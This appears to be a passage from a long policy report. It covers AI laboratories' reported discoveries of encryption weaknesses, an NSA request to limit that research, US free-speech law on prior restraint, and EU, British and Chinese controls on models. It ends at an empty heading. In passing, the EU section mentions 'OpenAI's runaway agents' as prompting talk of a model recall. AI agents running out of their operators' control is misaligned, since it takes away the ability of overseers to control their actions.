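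The review group agreed that the attack posed no present danger but expected somebody to improve it soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The group also urged AI laboratories to work with the wider field. Chen had just told OpenAI's researchers not to try to break cryptography with the best AI models, but Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people trying to do so "should be encouraged", because people come to trust ciphers that survive such attempts.

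### The statements of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA issued their joint warning, which named neither the affected systems nor the companies. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin report that the agency suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

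A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a discovery other than the lattice papers, which many readers had assumed the agencies meant, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official declined to say who had made the discovery. The NSA's guidance also suggests that lattices were not the problem, because it left the lattice-based standards unchanged and told people to move to them.

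That evening eight companies backed the government's guidance in a joint statement. The Associated Press lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle. Competitors seldom sign a statement together this quickly, so they had probably prepared it beforehand. That would fit with the government and the companies agreeing on what to say in public, but it doesn't show that officials dictated the text or stopped anyone from saying more.

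The lack of detail annoyed some of the people who had to act on the warning. Industry sources cited in newmoney's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the Financial Times report, said large companies had asked the government to explain the threat and release more about the findings. They asked the government even though OpenAI and Anthropic had the findings. Perhaps they believed that officials controlled the release of the details. They may also have wanted the government to calm their customers, since the two laboratories could hardly have done so alone.

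### What the newspapers reported the next day

The New York Times and the Financial Times both reported the NSA's request on 3 December, citing unnamed sources. According to Cornelißen's summary of the New York Times report, the NSA made the request before its public warning, and the request reflected growing concern within the agency.

Summaries differ on what the NSA wanted. According to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research or keep it to small teams. HeadTopics describes both a pause and a request to work only through tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. These outlets were mostly summarising the same two newspapers, so their agreement adds little evidence that the NSA made a request.

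Under a full pause, nobody would get new findings, including the NSA. Under the small-team version, discoveries would continue, but fewer people would learn of them and the agency would hear about them early. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it could have wanted that arrangement for defence, espionage or both. The published accounts do not establish which.

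The Financial Times also reported that unpublished results from OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning, and that the companies and the government had worked closely together on the response. One of its sources said the lattice papers were less significant and that people were confusing them with the more serious disclosures. Two people briefed on the discoveries said RSA-2048 remained unbroken.

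The most useful named source was Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who had played down the lattice papers earlier that week. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the NCSC judged that the attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". Whitehouse advised organisations to keep to their existing timetable, which gives them until 2031 to move their most important systems to new encryption.

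Whitehouse took the other discovery much more seriously. He called it new and valid, but agreed with the Americans that it posed no immediate danger. The centre said it affects other algorithms in use today. Whitehouse had just played down the first discovery, so he was probably not exaggerating the second.

Whitehouse's remarks show that a second government's specialists accept the finding. HeadTopics calls the remarks "another independent confirmation", which is too generous because the NCSC learned of the discovery from the NSA, as newmoney notes. Whitehouse said nothing about a request to pause.

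### How firm each claim is

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December, so one important claim that had only been reported is now documented. The status of the other claims is given below.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies told the government of discoveries that affect encryption in use | Documented | Statement by three US agencies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic made such discoveries | Documented | Their joint statement of 5 December |
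| The discovery behind the warning is not the one in the lattice papers | Documented | The NCSC, on the record; also an unnamed US official |
| RSA-2048 remains unbroken | Reported | Two unnamed people briefed on the findings |
| The weakness concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of encryption methods | Inferred | A cryptographer's reading of the NSA guidance |
| OpenAI limited its own research in November | Reported | An internal message seen by The Information |
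| The NSA asked both companies to pause or confine their research | Reported | Unnamed sources in two newspapers |
| The companies did as the NSA asked | Unknown | No account from either company |
| Officials ordered anyone to keep the details secret | No evidence | |

The companies' remark in the 5 December statement about consulting the government shows that officials have a say in when findings are disclosed. It doesn't confirm the reported request, which concerned the research itself, because a company could consult the NSA about everything it publishes and still search for weaknesses on a large scale.

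Chen's message doesn't prove that OpenAI complied with the NSA's request, because it isn't clear which came first. The NSA reportedly made the request before the rumours began in late November, but no account gives a date. If officials asked in October, Chen may have been following their request and giving his staff a different reason. If they asked on 20 November, OpenAI had already restricted the work unprompted and had largely done what the NSA wanted. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI had closed off its cryptography research earlier, which slightly favours the second version.

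Anthropic's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. It published the lattice papers at the end of November, probably after the request. Perhaps the NSA had no objection, since the government had seen the drafts and the attack was impractical. The request may also have covered only future research, not finished papers. Or Anthropic may have refused, which nothing published so far rules out.

Even full compliance would have restricted only two companies. Anthropic's July attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, took about 60 hours of work and roughly $100,000 of computing, CzechCrunch reports. That is a modest budget for a large company or an intelligence service, although few had a model as capable as the one Anthropic used. OpenAI has also released models that anyone can download, Free Press Journal notes. Anyone who finds a flaw using one of them can choose whether to report it privately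 or post it, so the NSA would have to keep making requests, including to people it may not know about.

### Published mathematics and the case against a general ban

Given what has been published, it is very unlikely that the government now routinely keeps the important outputs of frontier models secret. Some commentators have suggested that it does, but their claim goes beyond the reports.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in a collection titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Some covered number theory, which underlies much of modern encryption. A government that was suppressing advanced AI mathematics in general would be very unlikely to have allowed this release.

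According to the newsletter therandomarchivist, OpenAI and Anthropic also both published solutions to Valiant's conjecture on 23 November. The conjecture, from 1979, concerns how much arithmetic certain calculations need, and solving it doesn't break any encryption. If that date is right, both companies were still releasing major theoretical results well after OpenAI's internal limit.

Anthropic's lattice papers are the best evidence against the idea that officials have forbidden AI companies to publish any attack on encryption, because they concern cryptography itself. The company published them even though the government had the drafts beforehand, the work used unreleased models, and the main result weakened confidence in standards that the government recommends.

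None of this is much evidence for or against a selective restriction. If OpenAI had had 725 manuscripts in October and officials had asked it to withhold three, the public would still have seen 722. Withholding a handful of dangerous results would barely change the volume of published work, so that volume can't show whether officials have restricted any. The October release also came before Chen's message and perhaps before the NSA's request, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI has withheld since.

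Results with no practical effect appeared in full, while results that affect systems in use remain unpublished. This pattern would arise if a government withheld only the dangerous findings, but also if companies followed the ordinary security practice of keeping a flaw quiet until the repair is ready. Banks, for example, have to test a new encryption method with their payment processors before switching to it.

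A gap in OpenAI's publications on one subject would not show that the NSA had intervened either. Chen had reportedly told staff not to prompt the models on certain subjects, including lattices, so a year without new lattice papers could be a result of that instruction.

Whether the companies eventually publish the details may be more informative than the absence of those details now. Once operators have replaced the vulnerable systems, the companies will no longer have the usual reason to withhold the findings. If they then publish them with dates, readers can see how long the delay lasted and whether the repairs needed that long. If the findings stay secret long after the systems are replaced, ordinary security practice will explain the secrecy much less well, and a government restriction will become a better explanation.

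## Free speech limits on government secrecy

As far as the public record shows, officials have asked AI companies to hold back findings but have never ordered them to. An order would raise a constitutional problem. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a scheme for classifying private AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional. Applied to an order against one laboratory, the argument has three premises:

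1. A finding, such as a proof that a cipher is weak, is speech.
2. An order forbidding its publication is a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before publication.
3. Courts allow a prior restraint only if the government proves that publication would do extreme and immediate harm, and it could not prove that about an AI finding.

The first two premises hold up well for a written proof. The claim about harm is much less secure, especially for working attack code.

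### Proofs and source code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The majority had "no doubt" that requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would call for scrutiny as a prior restraint. That reasoning applies almost exactly to the proof in the test case.

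The judgment is not binding precedent because the court withdrew it later that year, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records. The full court had agreed to rehear the case, but the Commerce Department loosened its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never produced a ruling.

Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), thought that most people who want encryption code want to run it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. The Sixth Circuit took a middle position in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. National security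 can outweigh the interest in speech, though officials must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed this test.

In a more recent case about files for 3D-printed guns, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit accepted that code can be speech but ruled against the company that wanted to distribute the files. The company hadn't given enough facts to show that its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). "Purely functional code" with no actual or intended expressive use gets no protection, according to the ruling, as quoted in Colion Noir's *Third Circuit*. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of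 expressiveness.

These rulings protect the laboratory's attack code less than its proof. Bernstein submitted his code without a component it needed to encrypt anything, so it was plainly an explanation of an idea. The laboratory's code works, but a court would probably still treat it as speech because other cryptographers would read and run it to check the claim. The judges would then weigh what a thief could do with it.

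### Text that a model wrote

A machine produced the proof in the test case, and courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that stage to hold that the words were protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. The same essay contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which the court applied ordinary defamation rules, as though ChatGPT's output were a publisher's speech.

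Those who want First Amendment protection for AI outputs mostly base it on the rights of users and developers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and build guardrails. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also thinks that many chatbot outputs qualify. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that without any protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

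The editorial argument is weaker when an answer surprised everyone who built the model, because nobody at the laboratory chose to say that the cipher was weak. Judges can also resist the argument, as *Meta v. Bonta*, an August 2026 ruling on social media feeds, shows. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that the judge saw personalised feeds as reflecting each user's interests, not as the platforms' own speech.

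The researcher's case doesn't depend on this dispute, because she has checked the proof and wants to publish it as a claim she believes. Newspapers have First Amendment protection when they print documents that somebody else wrote, and it would be odd if she had less protection because a model wrote the first draft.

### Publishing a result and serving a model

A company that sells access to a model, unlike an author with a finished text, offers a service that will produce text nobody has yet seen. Some models also act, for example by running code on other computers. The free-speech group FIRE, in *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, distinguishes AI that informs from AI that acts, while conceding that one system can do both. It borrows a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Under that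 test, the government may regulate conduct that carries a message if it has the constitutional power to do so, serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

Under this test, officials could defend limits on a model that breaks into networks by pointing to the break-ins, but they would find it harder to justify stopping the same model from explaining number theory. The June 2026 export order fell between these two cases because the Commerce Department feared what foreign users would do with Fable 5 but also cut off every harmless answer.

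Model weights probably have the least free speech protection. Mark and Scher argue that nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn an idea, so weights resemble object code, which instructs a machine. The Ninth Circuit majority in *Bernstein* limited its ruling to source code and left open whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher say the court refused to protect it. A scientist who releases weights so that others can study them might still show an expressive purpose.

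Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid activists to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. They think the reasoning could support restrictions on releasing dangerous models. That reasoning would apply to a company that knowingly provides a model to such a group, but it applies less well to public release, because the Court stressed that the ban covered only work coordinated with the groups, not independent speech.

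### Whether the order is a prior restraint

An injunction or official order that forbids a publication in advance is the classic prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that such orders are unconstitutional except in narrow cases, such as blocking news of when troopships sail. Mark and Scher point out that a secrecy marking doesn't restrain anyone outside government until officials try to enforce it against a publisher.

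A licensing rule can also be a prior restraint, even if officials would have granted the licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor may delay speech only for a short, fixed time. To suppress the speech, the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof, and the court must decide quickly. The export rules in *Bernstein* did not meet these requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

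Officials who used an is-informed letter to stop a paper would face the same objection. The June letter to Anthropic had no end date, and the Commerce Department never had to justify it to a judge. *Freedman* may not apply to that letter because it concerned access to a model, but a similar letter about a proof would almost certainly be a prior restraint.

Congress could make it a crime to publish certain attacks on encryption, and prosecutors could bring charges after publication without ever seeking a court order to block it. Judges would still test the law against the First Amendment, but without the heavy presumption of invalidity that they apply to orders blocking publication in advance.

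### The Pentagon Papers and the burden of proof

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, which a former analyst had leaked. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times*, and then the *Washington Post*, from publishing the material. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three in *New York Times v. United States*. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government carries a heavy burden to justify a prior restraint and had not met it.

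All nine justices wrote separately in the Pentagon Papers case, so the exact burden the government must meet to block publication is unclear. Mark and Scher use the best-known formula, that publication must surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, which comes from a concurrence by Justice Potter Stewart that only Justice Byron White joined. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed virtually no restraints on publication. White and Justice Thurgood Marshall also stressed that Congress had never authorised an injunction, so it is unclear how they would have voted if it had.

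### The hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act authorised an injunction in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb is built. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article to show that secrecy about the bomb's design was ineffective.

Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article in March 1979. He accepted that it would not let an amateur build a bomb, but thought it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, because it contained technical information about a weapon. He found that the government had satisfied both the Act and Stewart's test, and reasoned that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war.

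The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

The courts have therefore never decisively tested the "born secret" rule. One trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts, and the appeal ended without a decision. Warren had also found that publication would cause grave harm, so he did not have to decide whether Congress can bar a private person from publishing something merely because of its subject. The rule would be much easier to defend for a workable bomb design than for a harmless fact that falls within the definition.

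### Applying the burden to a cipher

The agencies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, which would weaken the government's case for blocking publication of the undisclosed discoveries, because Stewart's test requires immediate harm. Government lawyers would reply that the NSA called the threat "significant" the same day and, as WPXI reports, warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. An adversary that has stored a message needs only the method to read it. But that harm might be years away, and the same messages will become readable anyway if quantum computers arrive.

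The test case is harder for the laboratory because its code breaks a cipher that banks use today. If criminals could empty accounts within hours of publication, the harm would be direct and immediate, and nobody could take the code back. A judge might well forbid publication for a few weeks while the banks replace the cipher. An order without an end date would be much harder to justify, because the danger would shrink as more banks made the change.

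The government would also have to show that an order would work. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently, and a third laboratory might do the same. News of the discoveries also spread quickly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. A rumour like this reveals where to look but not the method, so an order could still protect the method.

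The government can delay publication even in a case it loses. The *Times* stopped printing the Pentagon Papers for about two weeks in 1971 while the courts considered the case, and *The Progressive* waited six months to publish its article. A temporary order may be all the government needs if the secret is a flaw that engineers can repair in a month.

### People who agreed to secrecy

Authors lose much of this protection if they have promised the government secrecy. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review that his employment agreement required. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced the agreement and made him hand over his profits.

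Reviewers can delete only some kinds of material from a submitted text. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an earlier case about another former CIA officer, an appeals court allowed the agency to remove classified information but not unclassified material or facts the government had already released.

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so a promise of secrecy to a company is treated differently. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the undisclosed discoveries are "sworn to secrecy" and risk being cut off from further information if they talk. He doesn't say who they made that promise to. If they signed agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI, those companies could enforce them under ordinary contract law, while an agreement with the NSA would be more like Snepp's.

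### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade people not to speak but may not threaten them into silence. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young readers, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and told them it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that the notices were unconstitutional informal censorship, even though the commission had no power to punish anyone itself.

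The modern test comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, was coercion. It endorsed four factors that lower courts had used to identify coercion, none of which is decisive alone.

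| Factor | What is known about the NSA's reported request |
|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Press accounts call it a request; nobody has published the text |
| Power over the recipient | The NSA does not license AI companies, but its director determines which models count as covered frontier models |
| Whether the recipient perceived a threat | Neither company has said; Anthropic published its lattice papers, probably afterwards |
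| Mention of bad consequences | None reported |

On these facts a court would probably treat the request as persuasion. The companies' lawyers could answer that the request should be judged in light of the government's other actions in 2026. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a contract dispute. EFF quotes a California judge calling that "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and it describes the June export order as part of the same campaign. But the defence and commerce secretaries took those steps, over other demands, and an appeals court has since upheld one of them. The companies would need evidence connecting those steps to the NSA's request, such as an official who mentioned export licences during the conversation.

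The request also reportedly concerned research. A company that stops asking its models about ciphers gives up a way of learning, and judges have said much less about limits on research than about censorship of a finished paper.

It can also be hard to prove that the government caused a private company to suppress speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts, so the plaintiffs couldn't show that the officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more.

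### The broken cipher under three sets of facts

Suppose first that the laboratory has no government contract and the researcher has signed nothing. Officials would struggle to find a law that lets them forbid publication of the proof, since it is not classified, has nothing to do with nuclear weapons and is not in a patent application. If they went to court anyway, the laboratory would very probably win the right to publish it. A court could block publication of the attack code for a few weeks if the government brought evidence of imminent theft and a date by which the banks would be safe.

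If the laboratory had found the weakness under a defence contract, and both it and the researcher had agreed to submit related papers for review, she would have to submit the draft before posting it under *Snepp*, even if she was sure it contained nothing secret. If reviewers deleted the proof as classified, she could challenge that decision in court, but her position would be much weaker than *The Progressive*'s was.

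In the last version, an NSA official phones the laboratory and asks it to delay publication. The laboratory can refuse and publish immediately. If it agrees, the researcher has no constitutional claim against her employer, and to sue the NSA she would have to show that the agency coerced the laboratory and that the laboratory would otherwise have let her publish. Mark Chen reportedly gave OpenAI's staff his own safety reason for restricting such work. A similar memo at her laboratory could defeat her suit by suggesting that the laboratory would have restricted the work anyway. A bank that wants to know whether its cipher is safe would have no better chance in court, because *Murthy* also requires would-be readers to show a concrete connection to the speaker whose work was withheld.

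## Restrictions outside the United States

The First Amendment binds only American officials, and other governments work under different limits. The European Union (EU) regulates which models companies may sell, China is preparing to license the export of model weights, and Britain relies mostly on developers' cooperation. All three can keep some information secret, but no public record shows that any of them has done so with a finding that a private AI laboratory made on its own. In China, such a decision might well leave no public trace.

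### What officials can make secret

EU institutions classify their own documents, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, could classify its report on a model. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, accordingly excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The law of a European laboratory's own country therefore determines whether its proof is secret.

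Some of those laws go further than the American classification order. Germany's criminal code defines a state secret as knowledge, whoever produced it, that is accessible to only a limited group and must be kept from foreign powers to prevent serious harm to the country's external security. If a Berlin laboratory had discovered the cipher break in the earlier test case, its proof could be a state secret even without a government contract. But the ordinary disclosure offence also requires that an official body has kept the secret or had others keep it, so officials would probably have to contact the laboratory before that offence could apply.

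Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers civil servants, government contractors and people who receive information from them. The broader National Security Act 2023 criminalises obtaining or disclosing protected information for a foreign power or to benefit one, even if the information does not belong to the government. A separate offence covers trade secrets. Either offence could apply to a spy who stole model weights from a company in London, but a researcher who published her own proof for her own reasons would not be committing an offence under these rules.

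The Patents Act 1977 lets the British patent office issue directions forbidding publication of patent applications that might harm national security. The government must review each direction at least once a year, and breaching one is punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act also stops British residents from filing sensitive applications abroad first, unless they have permission or have waited six weeks after filing at home. As in America, a laboratory that never applies for a patent is not subject to these rules. No known direction concerns a frontier model.

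China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers matters that affect national security and interests, including those in science and technology. Officials must designate a secret through a legal procedure, but unlike American classification rules, the law does not require that the government own or control the information.

A Chinese regulation on software flaws applies more directly to findings. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The regulation also generally forbids publishing a flaw before a fix is ready, and forbids giving an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. These rules would cover many of the flaws that a model like Mythos finds. In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had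 reported a serious flaw in the Log4j software to its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. The regulation probably also covers working attack code against a banking app, but it applies less clearly to a weakness in a cipher's mathematics.

### What officials can keep off the market

The Commission has the clearest legal power to remove a model from sale. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The procedure can have four stages:

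1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. It can demand access through an API or to the source code.
3. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has substantiated. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
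4. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company during the process, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers legally binding. This resembles how Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department ended, except that the European procedure is set out in a published law and the company can appeal to the EU's courts. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act doesn't require developers to wait for its approval.

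The Commission has so far taken only the first step, requesting information from companies. Lawyers disagree about the date of the requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the Commission hasn't named the companies that received it. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

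Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead connects the 30 companies with safety measures, which may confuse the two sets. It adds that Chinese firms received requests and that a request doesn't imply wrongdoing.

On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), Brussels had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents, as it did here with OpenAI's runaway agents. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). There is no public record of a completed evaluation or of an order to restrict a model.

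Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with developers' permission and can't block a release. The institute's 2024 statement of its approach said that it is not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. It publishes research papers, its testing software and some results. But it keeps its detailed methods confidential so that developers can't train models to pass its tests, and it withholds commercially sensitive and national security information. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colours. Outsiders can therefore learn of a danger without always learning which model poses it or how the institute measured it.

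In China a company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the mainland public, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company first assesses the service's security, including by testing whether the model refuses forbidden questions, and the internet regulator then reviews the application. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 registered services. Registration is much closer to licensing than the American review is, and China uses it routinely. But the rules exempt research, internal use and services for customers abroad, and they mainly cover what a chatbot tells Chinese users, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into foreign networks.

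### What officials can stop at the border

The EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, sets a common list of items that need an export licence. Member states' authorities decide on applications. Sending listed software or technology abroad electronically counts as an export. The November 2025 update added quantum computers and some advanced chips but no entry for model weights. A member state can still require a licence for an unlisted item for public security reasons, but no country is known to have done this for a frontier model.

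British export law is similar in structure, but the Export Control Act 2002 adds an unusual protection by barring ministers from regulating ordinary scientific communication or the publication of information unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a foreign engineer in London can usually work with a company's model weights without an export licence.

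British ministers can also block deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. The technology was nowhere near as advanced as a frontier model, but the case shows that the Act can restrict technology licences as well as company sales.

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. In the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six of these are proposed prohibitions and 17 are proposed restrictions. The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, according to HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

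According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. They would also need a licence to export AI tools that find software flaws if the tools perform above a set standard. The measures would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if that AI could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

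Only the size test would clearly cover any Chinese models today. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that no released Chinese model had used more than about a fifth of the threshold computation by 20 October, while four had at least two trillion parameters. The ranking test is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and a model could qualify on usage or training efficiency alone.

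The commerce ministry's answers to questions, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), explain how the draft would treat a restricted model.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
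| On a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| As newly published weights | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

China would therefore control model weights but not restrict foreign access. By contrast, in June the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two models whose weights Anthropic had never offered to customers.

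One part of Announcement 48 is already law. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it there or transferring control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It also reads the rule on transfers of control as a response to Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase.

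In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials had also asked about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights and might use the catalogue to impose such limits. The October draft makes both reports more credible, although it is milder than some of the ideas they described. No company has said that officials made it withhold a finished model.

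Bloomberg reported in May that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies in China, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before going abroad (reprinted in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By late September the requirement covered some executives' spouses and children, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report.

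The Chinese government hasn't confirmed these accounts, but its 2012 exit and entry law lets authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security or interests. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes newer rules aimed at engineers, founders and specialists. Travel limits can keep an engineer's knowledge of how to train the next model in the country, which controls on files cannot do.

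### What the Wassenaar Arrangement covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international forum for coordinating export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. It dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Britain, Russia and nearly every EU country, but not China. Members agree on control lists by consensus, but the arrangement isn't a binding treaty, so each member writes the lists into its own laws and decides whether to grant licences. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, disagreement with Moscow has blocked many updates to the lists, and some members have adopted matching controls outside the arrangement.

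The Wassenaar lists don't name model weights or access to a model, but they do cover some of what a model might produce. One entry covers products designed or modified to defeat encryption, along with related software, so the attack code in the test case could qualify. Another covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver programs that secretly break into computers. A general-purpose model wouldn't easily fit either description, because its developer didn't design it for either task. The lists also exclude software and technology in the public domain, so they wouldn't cover the proof after publication.

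### When one country restricts and others don't

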